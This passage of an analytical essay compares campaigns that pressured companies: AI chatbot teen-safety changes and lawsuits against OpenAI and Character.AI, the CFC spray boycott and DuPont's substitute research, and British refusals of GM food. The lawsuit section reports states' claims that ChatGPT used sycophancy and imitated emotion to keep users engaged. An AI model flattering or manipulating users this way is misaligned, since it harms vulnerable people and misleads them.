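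Even a fairly accurate age-prediction system would make many mistakes. If 100 of every 1,000 users are minors, a system that correctly flags 90 percent of them and wrongly flags 5 percent of adults would give the adult version to 10 minors and the restricted version to 45 adults. OpenAI could catch more minors by lowering the threshold for flagging users, but it would then annoy more of the adults who already find ChatGPT too cautious. Age prediction also doesn't protect vulnerable adults, who may be at risk from the same behavior.

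Character.AI went further than OpenAI, which kept teenagers on ChatGPT under stricter rules. On October 29, 2025, Character.AI announced that it would end open-ended chat for users under 18 by November 25 and limit them to two hours a day until then. They could still use other features, such as making videos and stories with its characters. The company said minors were less than a tenth of its users, so the change affected a smaller share of users than the app's reputation among teenagers might suggest. Still, it removed the activity that had made the app popular with them.

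### Whether the protections work

OpenAI has published before-and-after results for a separate change made on October 3, 2025. More than 170 mental health experts helped it retrain ChatGPT's default model to recognize distress and direct people to help in the real world. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reports 65 to 80 percent fewer responses that fell short of what the company wanted. The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations* gives the share of test answers that followed OpenAI's rules:

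| Subject of the conversation | GPT-5, August 2025 version | GPT-5, October 2025 version |
|---|---|---|
| Psychosis | 27% | 92% |
| Suicide | 77% | 91% |
| Emotional dependence on the chatbot | 50% | 97% |

The August scores make the safety case for removing GPT-4o less clear. GPT-5 was less sycophantic from the start, but the version running that month followed OpenAI's later rules on emotional dependence only half the time. Most of the improvement came in October, after the Raine lawsuit and the Senate hearing, although OpenAI had said at GPT-5's launch that it was already working on mental health.

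Outside experts reviewed more than 1,800 answers and found a smaller improvement, with the updated GPT-5 giving 39 to 52 percent fewer problematic answers than GPT-4o. OpenAI organized this review too. None of these measurements shows whether fewer people came to harm. To find that out, researchers would need to follow users over time and compare them with similar people who didn't use the chatbot.

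There is less evidence on age limits. In October 2025, *Washington Post* columnist Geoffrey Fowler got around ChatGPT's parental controls within minutes by logging out and opening a new account on the same computer. One adult's experiment can't show how many teenagers do this, but the method required no technical skill. A useful test of age prediction would run the system on accounts whose owners' ages are known and report how often it misclassifies minors as adults and adults as minors.

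It is also unclear where Character.AI's young users went. In a Pew Research Center survey of American teenagers shortly before the company's announcement, 59 percent said they used ChatGPT and 9 percent said they used Character.AI. Many of those who lost open-ended chat probably already had another chatbot on their phones. Any who moved to ChatGPT may have found better crisis responses, but any who chose a smaller companion app or lied about their age may have been no safer than before.

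### Separating publicity from legal pressure

Users got what they wanted from OpenAI without going to court, while the changes for teenagers came amid lawsuits and government inquiries.

| Change | Public pressure | Legal pressure |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o update rolled back, April 2025 | A few days of complaints and ridicule | No known part in the decision |
| GPT-4o restored, August 2025 | One day of protest, with some canceled subscriptions | No known part in the decision |
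| ChatGPT's parental controls, September 2025 | News coverage of Adam Raine's death | The Raine lawsuit, the FTC inquiry and a Senate hearing |
| End of open-ended chat for minors on Character.AI, November 2025 | A year of coverage of Sewell Setzer's death | Several lawsuits, the ruling for Garcia, the FTC inquiry and a proposed federal ban |

In OpenAI's case, the effects of publicity and the law are nearly impossible to separate. The company promised parental controls a week after the Raines sued, far too soon for any ruling to have forced it. But the lawsuit also created the publicity, because the complaint quoted from Adam's conversations with ChatGPT. If the Raines had only given interviews, they might have drawn less attention, and they would have had no claim for damages to keep pressure on the company once reporters lost interest.

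Character.AI is a better comparison because the publicity came a year before its largest concession. After Garcia sued in 2024, the company added warnings, a separate model for teenagers and reports for parents, but it kept open-ended chat. It ended that feature only after Conway's ruling, more family lawsuits and the FTC's inquiry, and one day after two senators introduced a bill to ban AI companions for minors. The company cited both news reports and questions from regulators. Publicity alone had produced smaller changes, which suggests that legal pressure mattered for the larger one.

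California had also just passed the first detailed state law on companion chatbots. Since January 2026 it has required operators to have a procedure for responding to suicidal users, to remind minors regularly that they are talking to software, and to keep sexually explicit material from them. Families can sue over violations. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a stricter bill that would have kept many companion chatbots from minors, arguing that it could amount to a broad ban. Character.AI's ban on open-ended chat for minors therefore went beyond what California required.

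### Character.AI's sale and the new lawsuits against OpenAI

Character.AI filed for bankruptcy in October 2026. In *An Update on Character.ai* (2026), the company blamed "significant legal, regulatory, and operational headwinds". Koebler (2026), in *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work*, reports that its court filings described the business as unsustainable even without the legal costs, so the parents may not have put it out of business. Investors had valued the company at $1 billion in 2023, when it had no revenue.

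Character.AI's chatbots are likely to continue under another owner. In *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), the company named Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC as the winning bidder for its app, brand and AI models. The bid was worth over $32 million, including $24.7 million in cash, and covered 21 million user accounts, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026). The sale still needed a judge's approval, with a hearing set for December 7 and 8.

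The deal excludes the accounts and data of users under 18, which keeps their old conversations from the new owner but doesn't stop a teenager from opening a new account with a false age. Character.AI says the buyer is committed to its safety standards. Thirty-nine states and the District of Columbia sought firmer assurances and set nine conditions for the sale, mostly about user data, but the draft contract offered to bidders in November included none of them (Rijo (2026), in *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions*). If the judge does not write such conditions into the sale order, the protections that parents won will depend largely on the buyer's choices and on state law.

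OpenAI, a much richer company, faces a growing number of lawsuits. Florida sued it in June 2026, and eight more states followed on October 14. Tech Justice Law, an advocacy organization, filed four more private cases the same day, including one over the death of a 15-year-old. The group and other lawyers had already filed a dozen, many of which California's courts have combined into a single proceeding. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) describes the states' main claim as deception. The states say OpenAI told parents and the public that ChatGPT was safe when it was not, and that the company used sycophancy and imitated emotion to keep people engaged. They also accuse OpenAI of collecting children's data without proper consent.

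The states cite as evidence OpenAI's pledge to devote a larger share of its computing power to safety research. They say that OpenAI did not do so and that the pledge helped create a false impression of safety. If the states win on this point, public pledges about research may become enforceable under consumer protection law, unlike Google's 2018 weapons pledge, which nobody could enforce. Companies might also respond by making fewer pledges.

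## The boycott of CFC spray cans and the search for substitutes

AI companies rarely publish what they spend on disputed research, so outsiders can seldom tell whether a campaign changed that spending. More is known about DuPont, the chemical company that dominated world production of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in spray cans, refrigerators and plastic foam. DuPont looked for substitutes in the 1970s while Americans were turning against CFC sprays, gave up in the early 1980s when the pressure eased, and resumed in 1986 when it expected governments to limit the gases.

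### What CFCs did, and the 1974 warning

CFCs do not burn, are barely toxic and boil well below room temperature. General Motors patented them around 1929 for refrigerators, where they absorb heat as they evaporate inside the cabinet and release it outside. In a spray can, the CFC boils as it leaves the nozzle and breaks the hairspray or deodorant into a fine mist. Foam makers used CFC gas to blow bubbles in plastic, and the gas left in the bubbles made the foam a good insulator.

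In June 1974 Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, chemists at the University of California, Irvine, proposed in *Nature* that CFCs could destroy the ozone layer, which absorbs most of the sun's harmful ultraviolet radiation. CFCs are so stable that they drift up to the stratosphere intact. There, ultraviolet light breaks them apart and frees chlorine. A chlorine atom takes an oxygen atom from an ozone molecule, loses it to another oxygen atom, and can then destroy more ozone. Resources' *Aerosol Sprays*, an analysis from the time, put the loss at about 10,000 ozone molecules for each molecule of chlorine.

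Nobody had yet observed any damage to the ozone layer. Scientists estimated that past emissions had removed about 0.5 percent of the ozone, while natural changes could move the total by 5 percent in either direction. The National Academy of Sciences largely supported the theory in September 1976. Its best estimate was that emissions at the 1973 rate would eventually destroy about 7 percent of the layer.

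### How Americans gave up CFC sprays

Molina and Rowland also called publicly for a boycott and ban of CFC hairsprays, deodorants and similar products. These products were a sensible target because they accounted for about half of the damage, according to *The global search and commercialization of alternatives and substitutes for ozone-depleting substances* (Andersen, Sherman and colleagues, 2018). A spray can releases its gas at once, whereas a refrigerator holds it for years. Home refrigerators produced less than 1 percent of worldwide releases.

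The industry questioned the science in full-page newspaper advertisements, and one trade magazine reportedly suggested that the two chemists were Soviet agents. Regulators were cautious at first. In November 1974, the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an environmental group, asked the Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) to ban CFC sprays. The commission refused in July 1975, citing insufficient evidence.

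Shoppers and manufacturers began to turn away from CFC spray cans before regulation required it. In June 1975 SC Johnson, the fifth-largest US maker of aerosols, announced that it would stop using CFCs. According to the company's *Taking CFCs Out of Aerosols*, one executive wanted to wait for a longer study before acting on "emotion", but the chief executive, Sam Johnson, thought the evidence was already strong enough. Other large companies, including Gillette, followed and advertised their CFC-free products. Maxwell and Briscoe's *There's Money in the Air* (1997) estimates that these decisions put as much as a quarter of DuPont's CFC business at risk.

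World production of the two main types, CFC-11 and CFC-12, fell 14 percent, from 812,500 metric tons in 1974 to 695,000 in 1975. These totals come from AFEAS's *Annual Global Fluorocarbon Production*, which adds up reports from the major producers. The 1975 drop occurred entirely in the United States, and Resources attributed it to bad publicity. A recession may have contributed, since production recovered to 750,600 tons in 1976. It then fell to 703,300 in 1977 and 680,900 in 1978.

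American spray cans released 511 million pounds of CFCs in 1973 and about 300 million in 1977, 41 percent less, according to EPA's *Government Ban on Fluorocarbon Gases in Aerosol Products Begins October 15 [1978]* (1978). The federal ban had not yet taken effect, but agencies had announced their plans in late 1976, so some of the later reduction came from companies preparing for the law. The government also encouraged the boycott. CPSC said new warning labels on CFC sprays were meant to persuade consumers to cut back voluntarily.

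The ban took effect in three steps. Chemical companies had to stop making CFCs for most sprays on October 15, 1978, spray manufacturers had to stop using them that December, and interstate shipments of the remaining stock ended in April 1979. Exemptions included some medical inhalers and aircraft maintenance products.

The Academy had advised waiting up to two years for better evidence, and calculated that the delay would change the eventual ozone loss by no more than a sixth of 1 percent. The commissioner of the Food and Drug Administration refused to wait because he thought even an uncertain risk was unreasonable when the sprays were mostly a convenience, according to Hoffmann and Klauder in *Fluorocarbons*, the agency's environmental study.

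### Why the switch was cheap

Spray makers already had substitutes for CFCs. They could use hydrocarbon gases, which cost less, or sell the same products as pump sprays, roll-ons, sticks and creams. Hydrocarbons burn easily, compressed gases (another substitute) lose pressure as the can empties, and pumps produce a less even mist, but most buyers could tolerate these drawbacks. The savings were large enough that Mexico's aerosol industry later led its own switch away from CFCs.

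The concession therefore cost S. C. Johnson little and gave it something to advertise. DuPont bore more of the cost, although few shoppers had bought anything from it directly. The boycott reached DuPont through its business customers, who could stop buying from it much more easily than it could replace them.

The speed of the change also reduced what DuPont could gain from research. Maxwell and Briscoe report that customers and regulators moved too fast for DuPont to bring a less harmful propellant to market. Hydrocarbons had already taken the place a new DuPont chemical might have filled.

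### The uses that kept growing

The table combines world sales of CFC-11 and CFC-12, in thousands of metric tons, from two 2002 publications by the United Nations climate secretariat (UNFCCC), *CFC-11 Sales by End-Use Category* and *CFC-12 Sales by End-Use Category*.

| Use | 1976 | 1982 | 1987 | 1990 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spray cans | 432 | 208 | 225 | 49 |
| Refrigeration and air conditioning | 155 | 180 | 247 | 182 |
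| Plastic foam | 112 | 177 | 291 | 211 |
| Other | 52 | 34 | 44 | 22 |
| Total | 751 | 599 | 807 | 464 |

By 1987, CFC sales for spray cans were about half what they had been in 1976, but increased sales for foam and cooling had more than made up the difference. Total production was back within 1 percent of its 1974 peak. Production of a third type, CFC-113, which electronics factories used to clean circuit boards, grew from 83,400 tons in 1974 to 225,800 in 1987. With CFC-113 included, production in 1987 was 15 percent above the 1974 level.

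Few consumers knew about these uses. Shoppers could read the label on a deodorant, but they couldn't tell how a factory had cleaned the circuit boards in a television. People who knew that their refrigerator or car air conditioner contained CFCs had no CFC-free alternative like the pump spray to buy instead.

Most European companies kept CFCs in their sprays, and producers such as Britain's ICI and France's Atochem kept supplying the chemicals. Andersen and colleagues point out that the aerosols European companies sold in the United States were CFC-free after the American ban, so technology was not the obstacle. Maxwell and Briscoe estimate that US producers lost 20 percent of the world market because of the ban.

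### DuPont's research starts, stops and restarts

DuPont had begun asking where CFCs went before Molina and Rowland published. In 1972 it invited other producers to discuss the question, and 19 companies set up a panel that eventually paid for at least $20 million of research on the atmosphere and the effects of the gases. The search for substitutes was separate. The table shows DuPont's spending on that search alongside the pressure on CFCs at the time, with spending figures from *The Business of Ozone Layer Protection* (Falkner, 2005).

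| Period | Pressure on CFCs | DuPont's work on substitutes |
|---|---|---|
| 1975–1979 | Boycott, state laws and the US aerosol ban | About $70 million |
| Early 1980s | Little public attention and no new US limits | Funding withdrawn |
| 1986 | The ozone hole, treaty talks and the threat of US limits | Program revived |
| 1988 | Treaty signed the year before | More than $30 million |
| 1989 | Talks on ending production altogether | More than $45 million |

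Spending on research into substitutes averaged about $14 million a year in the 1970s. Consumer prices roughly doubled over the following decade, so this was worth nearly as much as the 1988 budget. Public pressure and the threat of regulation had led a company to pay for research that might replace one of its main products, a result no AI campaign has clearly achieved.

DuPont was still defending CFCs in public. According to *Du Pont*, a critical case study, the company warned that restrictions would threaten an industry with 200,000 jobs, and promised in a 1975 newspaper advertisement to stop production if "reputable evidence" showed a danger to health. Under this promise, DuPont itself judged which evidence was reputable, and it took almost 13 years to decide that the condition had been met.

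The research produced candidates, but Maxwell and Briscoe write that all of them proved too toxic or too expensive. DuPont gave a more favorable account in September 1986, saying that several alternatives had met its environmental criteria and suited some uses, although they still needed toxicity tests. The company said they lacked buyers because neither the market nor regulation had given anyone enough reason to switch. Richard Heckert, later DuPont's chairman, likewise recalled that substitutes "could never hope to compete" on price.

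In 1980 the EPA proposed extending limits to other uses of CFCs, and DuPont helped found an industry group to oppose the proposal. The threat of regulation soon faded, as the Reagan administration had little interest in new rules and National Academy of Sciences reports in 1982 and 1983 cut the predicted ozone loss to between 2 and 4 percent. Many Americans also seem to have thought that the aerosol ban had solved the problem. The boycott had removed the most visible product, which made it harder to hold public attention on other uses of CFCs, and DuPont dropped its research on substitutes.

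The NRDC kept up some legal pressure by suing the EPA for failing to act on its own 1980 finding that CFCs were dangerous. It won a settlement that required a decision on US production by 1986 (NRDC, *Clean Air Warrior*). In May 1985, British scientists reported a severe loss of ozone over Antarctica each spring, soon known as the ozone hole. Researchers did not yet agree on the cause, but the news revived public concern.

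In June 1986 two DuPont scientists, Joe Steed and Mac McFarland, modeled what would happen if CFC production kept growing, and found significant ozone loss in almost every scenario. That September DuPont announced its support for an international limit. It said substitutes could be ready in about five years if governments supplied the incentive, and it restarted its research before any treaty existed.

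### The Montreal Protocol

On September 16, 1987, 24 countries and the European Commission signed the Montreal Protocol, which required industrialized countries to halve their CFC production and use by about the end of the century. DuPont supported the treaty but had wanted a slower transition, over 20 to 30 years rather than the 10 the EPA had pushed for. The company still maintained that current emissions posed no immediate danger.

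The following March, an international panel that included McFarland reported that ozone was already declining over the Northern Hemisphere. DuPont then changed its position and announced that it would end CFC production entirely. Officials told the Los Angeles Times that substitutes for the most important uses were still at least five years away (*Phase-Out of CFCs Poses Challenge to Chemical Industry*).

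Governments agreed in London in 1990 to end CFC production by 2000 and created a fund to help developing countries switch. DuPont's researchers had filed 20 patents on new refrigerants by the end of 1989, and the company sold its first blends in 1991, according to ACHR News' *Still Developing Environmentally Safer Refrigerants*. Parson, in *Protecting the Ozone Layer*, also places the industry's main period of technical innovation after the Montreal Protocol, from 1987 to 1992.

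### Did DuPont support the treaty for profit?

Maxwell and Briscoe argue that DuPont supported a treaty to limit CFCs largely out of commercial interest. CFC-11 and CFC-12 had earned little since the late 1970s, when the collapse of the American aerosol market left factories with spare capacity and kept prices down. DuPont expected substitutes to sell for five to ten times as much, and few competitors had the skill or money to make them. But customers would not pay those prices while they could still buy CFCs, so only governments could create the market. A treaty would also bind DuPont's European rivals.

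If this is right, the boycott made CFCs less profitable, so DuPont had less to lose when governments proposed to limit them. The boycott would have helped bring about the treaty a decade later, in a way no campaigner had planned.

But profit alone does not explain the timing. CFCs were already a poor business in the early 1980s, when DuPont abandoned its substitutes and lobbied against new rules. The main differences in 1986 were the ozone hole and the growing likelihood of strict US regulation, which would have hurt DuPont more than a treaty that covered everyone. A company that simply wanted to sell replacements quickly would have had little reason to ask for 20 or 30 years.

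DuPont said it was following the science. One of its managers, Dwight Bedsole, told Congress that nobody had discussed the financial effects during the week of the 1988 decision. That may be true, but Maxwell and Briscoe write that the company had already worked out the commercial case in 1986. Falkner adds that the 1988 findings did not dictate any particular policy, and that most companies using CFCs still defended the original treaty.

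Some skeptics claimed that chemical companies had invented the ozone scare because their CFC patents were expiring. The original patents dated from around 1929 and lasted 17 years, so they had expired long before 1974. DuPont officials told Maxwell and Briscoe that patents had played no part in the decision, though they were unlikely to admit such a motive.

The profits were also far from certain. Electronics companies switched from CFC-113, the most profitable of DuPont's remaining CFCs, to water-based cleaning or to methods that needed no cleaning, without waiting for DuPont to offer a replacement. Congress taxed the windfall from scarce CFCs and restricted HCFCs, substitutes that do less damage to ozone but still contain chlorine. By 2017 only about 15 percent of the uses that once depended on ozone-depleting chemicals had moved to the fluorine-based gases that DuPont and its rivals hoped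 to sell. The prospect of profit probably made a treaty acceptable to DuPont, but the company wanted one in 1986 because of the threat of regulation.

### What consumers could do without a treaty

American consumers and the companies that served them had removed roughly two-fifths of the CFCs from the country's sprays before any federal ban took effect. The change has lasted about 50 years, helped by the law and the low price of hydrocarbons. If world sales of CFC-11 and CFC-12 for spray cans had stayed at their 1976 level through 1987, producers would have sold about 2.1 million more tons, equal to two and a half years of production at the 1987 rate. National bans caused part of that reduction.

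Consumers had a second success with foam food packaging. After the discovery of the ozone hole, campaigners and schoolchildren pressured McDonald's, and fast-food chains told their suppliers to find another material. The EPA then brokered an agreement under which packaging companies stopped using the main CFCs within a year. As with deodorant, people could see the product, considered it unnecessary and could accept a replacement.

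Before the 1987 Montreal Protocol, no boycott had produced a new refrigerant or persuaded most European spray makers to change. Within a few years of the treaty, Europe's aerosol companies switched to hydrocarbons, and world sales of the two main CFCs for spray cans fell by 78 percent between 1987 and 1990. By 2000, the companies that reported their production were making 96 percent less CFC-11 and CFC-12 than in 1987. Andersen and colleagues expect ozone-depleting chlorine and bromine to return to pre-1980 levels around the middle of this century if countries keep to the treaty.

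The treaty did not settle which substitutes were best. DuPont and other producers promoted hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which contain no chlorine but warm the climate. Greenpeace later pressed Coca-Cola to give them up. Production of the most common HFC, HFC-134a, rose from 189 tons in 1990 to 132,000 in 2000. In 2016 governments amended the Montreal Protocol to reduce HFCs too.

Greenpeace had offered an alternative in 1992, when it persuaded DKK Scharfenstein, a nearly bankrupt East German manufacturer, to build ten refrigerators cooled by hydrocarbons. It then helped market the design as "Greenfreeze". Germany's large manufacturers opposed it at first, but by 1996 it accounted for 90 percent of the country's household refrigerator market. It made no headway in North America, where safety rules effectively kept the flammable refrigerant out of homes and manufacturers had already committed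 to HFCs.

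## Genetically modified crops and the food companies that refused them

In 1998 and 1999 Britain's supermarkets removed genetically modified (GM) ingredients from their own-brand foods, although European regulators had approved those ingredients as safe. Farmers still grew plenty of conventional soybeans and corn, so the supermarkets had a substitute, as spray-can makers did when they gave up CFCs. The supermarkets' refusal deprived seed companies of a large market and influenced which crops those companies developed, and where.

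### What the first modified crops did

Genetic modification lets scientists insert a chosen gene, often from another species, into a plant. Most early GM crops were modified either to tolerate a herbicide or to resist insects. Herbicide-tolerant soybeans survive a weedkiller such as Monsanto's Roundup, so a farmer can spray the whole field and kill only the weeds. Bt corn and Bt potatoes carry a gene from the soil bacterium *Bacillus thuringiensis* and produce a protein that kills certain insects.

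These traits helped farmers but gave shoppers nothing they could see or taste. One exception was a tomato paste from the British company Zeneca, which was about 18 percent cheaper than ordinary paste, according to The Conversation's *Whatever happened to bans on GM produce in British supermarkets*. The cans were labeled as containing genetically altered tomatoes, yet the paste outsold its competitors in the summer of 1996, as Mohorčich (2018) reports in *What Can the Adoption of GM Foods Teach us*.

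### How the supermarkets gave way

Mad cow disease became a national crisis in Britain in March 1996 and left many Europeans doubting officials who said their food was safe. American exporters were also shipping GM and conventional soybeans mixed together, so shoppers could not easily avoid the GM ones. In surveys that Mohorčich cites, opposition to GM food rose from 33 to 53 percent in Britain between 1996 and 1999, and from 46 to 65 percent in France.

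The frozen food chain Iceland was the first in Britain to act. In March 1998 it promised that its own-label foods would contain no GM ingredients from May, according to Farmers Weekly's *Iceland pledge GM-free food* (1998). Many in the food industry had called such a guarantee impossible, but Iceland had found suppliers, mainly in the United States, that kept GM and non-GM soybeans apart. Safeway, another chain, planned to label its GM foods instead.

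Newspapers took up the issue early in 1999. A study published by UK Parliament examined the coverage from February 10 to 21 and singled out several "campaigning newspapers". Houchin (1999) reported in *Supermarkets raise resistance to GM produce* that callers jammed supermarkets' customer lines after "Frankenstein Foods" reached the headlines. Marks & Spencer and Sainsbury's announced bans on consecutive days in March. They also joined chains in France, Belgium, Switzerland, Italy and Ireland to find reliable supplies of non-GM ingredients.

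Tesco, Britain's largest supermarket chain, and the food manufacturer Unilever followed on April 27. Hours earlier, a cabinet minister, Jack Cunningham, had defended GM crops to members of Parliament and blamed "media hysteria" for distorting the debate. *Tesco and Unilever ban GM products* (Waugh, 1999) reported that Tesco would work with Greenpeace to find GM-free ingredients. The change affected few of Tesco's recipes, since just over 150 of its 20,000 own-label products contained modified soy or corn.

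Most customers had not asked food companies to remove GM ingredients. Tesco acted after a survey in which one in four respondents wanted GM products removed, according to Farmers Weekly's *Food giants join GM ban* (1999). Marks & Spencer told a House of Lords inquiry that its customers demanded a ban, but when members asked how many, the share turned out to be small. Even fewer customers actively wanted GM food, so a supermarket could lose some customers by keeping GM soy but almost none by removing it. A determined minority was therefore enough to get it removed.

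Sainsbury's also dropped the tomato paste, which was cheaper and which some shoppers had liked, even though the paste itself had drawn no public criticism. Levidow and Bijman (2002), in *Farm Inputs under Pressure from the European Food Industry*, think this happened because of the wider decision to exclude GM ingredients, which came out of a dispute about soybeans.

### Why supermarkets were an effective target

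In their study of the campaign, *Fighting for the Future of Food* (2010), the sociologist Rachel Schurman and the political scientist William Munro describe a chain of sales from seed companies to farmers, grain handlers, food processors, supermarkets and finally shoppers. Each business depends on the next one to buy its goods, so pressure on a buyer passes back up the chain. Farmers outside Europe avoided GM seed because European companies might refuse the harvest, and seed companies then had less reason to develop such seed.

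After twenty years of mergers, a few large chains dominated European food retailing and competed hard over quality. Schurman and Munro call the chains "both very powerful and very vulnerable". The chains could make suppliers change the ingredients in much of a country's food, but each feared losing customers to a rival that acted first. Campaigners therefore had to persuade only a handful of companies, and once the supermarket chain Iceland had rejected genetically modified ingredients, the others had to explain why they had not.

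Own-brand products made the chains more vulnerable. When a manufacturer's soup causes a scandal, the supermarket can blame the manufacturer, but a soup with the supermarket's name on it can damage trust in the whole store. The chains also did not need Monsanto, because they could buy conventional ingredients elsewhere. Levidow and Bijman found that the chains generally charged no extra for the non-GM versions.

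In the United States, grain handlers and processors were more concentrated than retailers, and GM ingredients were already widespread. Schurman and Munro (2009), in *Targeting capital*, conclude that the British movement effectively closed the British market while the American movement had a negligible impact. That may slightly understate the American movement's impact, given what happened to Monsanto's potato and wheat. But the contrast supports their main point, since many of the same arguments achieved much less against an industry with a different structure.

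### The European halt on approvals

Campaigners also used the European Union's approval process, in which any member government could object to a new GM crop or ask for more data. Greenpeace and Friends of the Earth connected officials in skeptical countries such as Austria and Denmark with scientists who questioned the companies' evidence. By 1998 so many requests had piled up that the process stalled. The last living GM plants approved before the halt were two carnations, in October of that year.

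In June 1999 Denmark, France, Greece, Italy and Luxembourg announced that they would block new approvals of GM products until the EU had rules for labeling them and tracing them through the food supply. Their *Statement by the Danish, Greek, French, Italian and Luxembourg delegations* (1999) listed restoring "public and market confidence" as one aim. The United States objected, and the Office of the US Trade Representative argued that the technology had a proven safety record.

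The halt was a moratorium in practice, though no EU law declared it. Scott reports in *Euro GM moratorium ends* that it ended on May 19, 2004, when the European Commission approved an insect-resistant sweet corn. But the approval did not bring GM food back to European shelves. Supermarkets had refused ingredients that were legal to sell before the halt, and legal permission alone gave them no reason to start stocking them.

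### Three decisions by Monsanto

Monsanto, the world's largest seller of GM seed, gave up three products between 1999 and 2004 without any regulator forbidding them.

The first, which campaigners named "Terminator", existed only on paper and in laboratories. It would have made a crop's seeds sterile, so that farmers could not save part of the harvest to plant the next year. This would have mattered most in poor countries. The US Department of Agriculture and Delta & Pine Land, a seed company that Monsanto planned to merge with, had patented one version. In June 1999 Gordon Conway, president of the Rockefeller Foundation, a large charity, urged Monsanto's board to abandon the idea. On October 4 Monsanto's chief executive publicly agreed in a letter to Conway, *Open Letter From Monsanto CEO Robert B. Shapiro* (1999).

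Monsanto gave up little by making the promise. Shapiro noted that the company did not yet own any sterile-seed technology, and that the version it hoped to acquire was at least five years from the market and might never work. In *Learning from the "Terminator" debacle*, Graham nevertheless attributes the decision to pressure, above all Conway's rebuke, at a time when Monsanto's image and share price were suffering. Shapiro did not rule out a related method that would switch off only the added trait and leave the seed fertile, so ETC Group's *Terminator Terminated?* (1999) warned supporters that the company was still working on similar technologies.

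The NewLeaf potato, by contrast, was already on sale. It produced its own Bt protein against the Colorado potato beetle, and US farmers increased their plantings from 10,000 acres in 1996 to about 50,000 in 1999, roughly 5 percent of the country's potatoes. But McCain, a Canadian maker of french fries, refused NewLeaf in 1999, and McDonald's told its suppliers in 2000 not to use it. Plantings fell by about 80 percent that year, according to *Monsanto drops its biotech potato*, and Monsanto stopped selling the seed after the spring of 2001.

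Sometimes a question from a customer was enough to make a grower drop genetically modified (GM) crops. Ronald Offutt, one of the largest US potato growers, used GM plants for about a fifth of his company's crop. He gave them up after Procter & Gamble, which used his potato flakes in Pringles, asked how soon he could supply flakes made only from conventional potatoes. IATP's *Monsanto's Biotech Spud Is Being Pulled*, a news report that the advocacy group reposted, also reports that most food executives considered the technology safe but worried about their customers. They chose potatoes because these were the easiest GM crop to refuse. Soybeans would have been much harder, since half the US crop was modified and manufacturers used soy in far more foods.

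Potato prices were also low, and farmers did not want to pay Monsanto's fee for NewLeaf seed, according to CropChoice's *Monsanto shelves transgenic potatoes* (2001). These problems help explain why NewLeaf never took more than 5 percent of the market, but not its sudden collapse in 2000, which followed several years of growth and came just as the large buyers withdrew.

Foreign buyers stopped Monsanto's herbicide-tolerant wheat before it went on sale. The company had begun field tests in 1997. Many American and Canadian farmers who grew other GM crops opposed this one because customers in Europe and Japan had told them they would not buy it (GMWatch's *Monsanto's share price hammered* (2004) reprints the news coverage). Scoop's *Monsanto Drops Genetically Engineered Wheat* quotes campaigners who cited the Canadian Wheat Board, which sold Canadian grain, as saying that 87 percent of its buyers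 required proof that wheat was not modified.

On May 10, 2004, Monsanto announced that it was "deferring" the wheat. It blamed a fall of nearly 25 percent in North American spring wheat acreage since 1997, according to The Western Producer's *Monsanto shelves GM wheat* (2004). The shrinking market was a real problem, but the refusals abroad would have shrunk it much further. Safety regulators were not the obstacle. The US Food and Drug Administration's record of its safety consultation on the wheat, *Biotechnology Consultation Note to the File BNF No. 000080* (2004), is dated ten weeks after Monsanto's announcement.

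| Decision | What Monsanto left open | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Not to sell sterile seed, 1999 | Other ways to stop farmers from reusing its traits | No known sales after 27 years |
| To stop selling NewLeaf, 2001 | No stated plan to return | Still off the market after 25 years |
| To shelve the wheat, 2004 | A launch in four to eight years, alongside other modified wheat | Not launched after 22 years |

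The promise not to sell sterile seed has faced the hardest test. In 2003 campaigners complained that a Monsanto employee had helped write an industry paper in favor of the technology. Monsanto acquired the disputed patent in 2007 when it bought Delta & Pine Land, and the German company Bayer bought Monsanto in 2018. Neither company is known to have sold sterile seed.

Other companies did develop modified potatoes and wheat. The American company Simplot won US approval for a potato that bruises less and, when fried, forms less acrylamide, a suspected cause of cancer. McDonald's and Frito-Lay said they would not use it either, as Claire Robinson reported for the campaign site GMWatch. Argentina has approved a drought-tolerant modified wheat from a local company, Bioceres. Monsanto's decisions therefore did not stop other companies from developing these crops, but the food companies' refusals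 limited Monsanto's competitors too.

### Where the research went

When Monsanto gave up wheat, it said it would shift research money to corn, cotton and oilseeds. Wheat had received less than 1 percent of its research budget, according to Times Higher Education's *The beginning of the end for genetically engineered crop technology?*, so there was little money to move. Still, the pressure moved research toward crops whose buyers objected less, whether or not those crops were safer. Factories turn much of the world's GM corn and soy into animal feed, oil and syrup, which shoppers seldom recognize as GM.

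Protest also affected research at companies that sold no food. *From Streets to Suites*, a study of German drug firms, found that the anti-biotechnology movement weakened the managers who championed the technology and made investment seem riskier. Some firms then moved money away from biotechnology projects in Germany and others did not, depending on how they made decisions.

The best-known relocation came in January 2012, when the German chemical company BASF announced that it would move the headquarters of its plant biotechnology business to Raleigh, North Carolina. A board member, Stefan Marcinowski, said that most European consumers, farmers and politicians did not accept the technology, so it made no sense to develop products only for Europe. BASF had spent 13 years getting EU approval for Amflora, a potato grown for industrial starch. DW's *Giving in?* (2012) reports that the company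 had to keep its German test sites under constant guard.

Chemistry World's *German chemical giant moves its transgenic plant operations from Europe to the US* described BASF's move as a transfer of research to America, but BASF also planned to strengthen its laboratories in Berlin and in Ghent, Belgium. It would cut 78 jobs and transfer 123, mainly to Raleigh, for a net loss to Europe of 140, according to the company's press release in GMWatch's *BASF moves GM division out of Europe* (2012). If those figures are consistent, about 60 jobs moved out of Europe, in a business that employed 840 people. Europe's greater loss was in products, because BASF stopped developing every crop meant to be grown only in Europe, including potatoes resistant to late blight and a wheat resistant to fungal disease.

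Farmers elsewhere planted more GM crops throughout the European campaign and ever since:

| Year | GM crops worldwide, million hectares |
|---|---|
| 1996 | 1.7 |
| 1999 | 39.9 |
| 2004 | 81.0 |
| 2016 | 185.1 |
| 2024 | 209.8 |
| 2025 | 216 |

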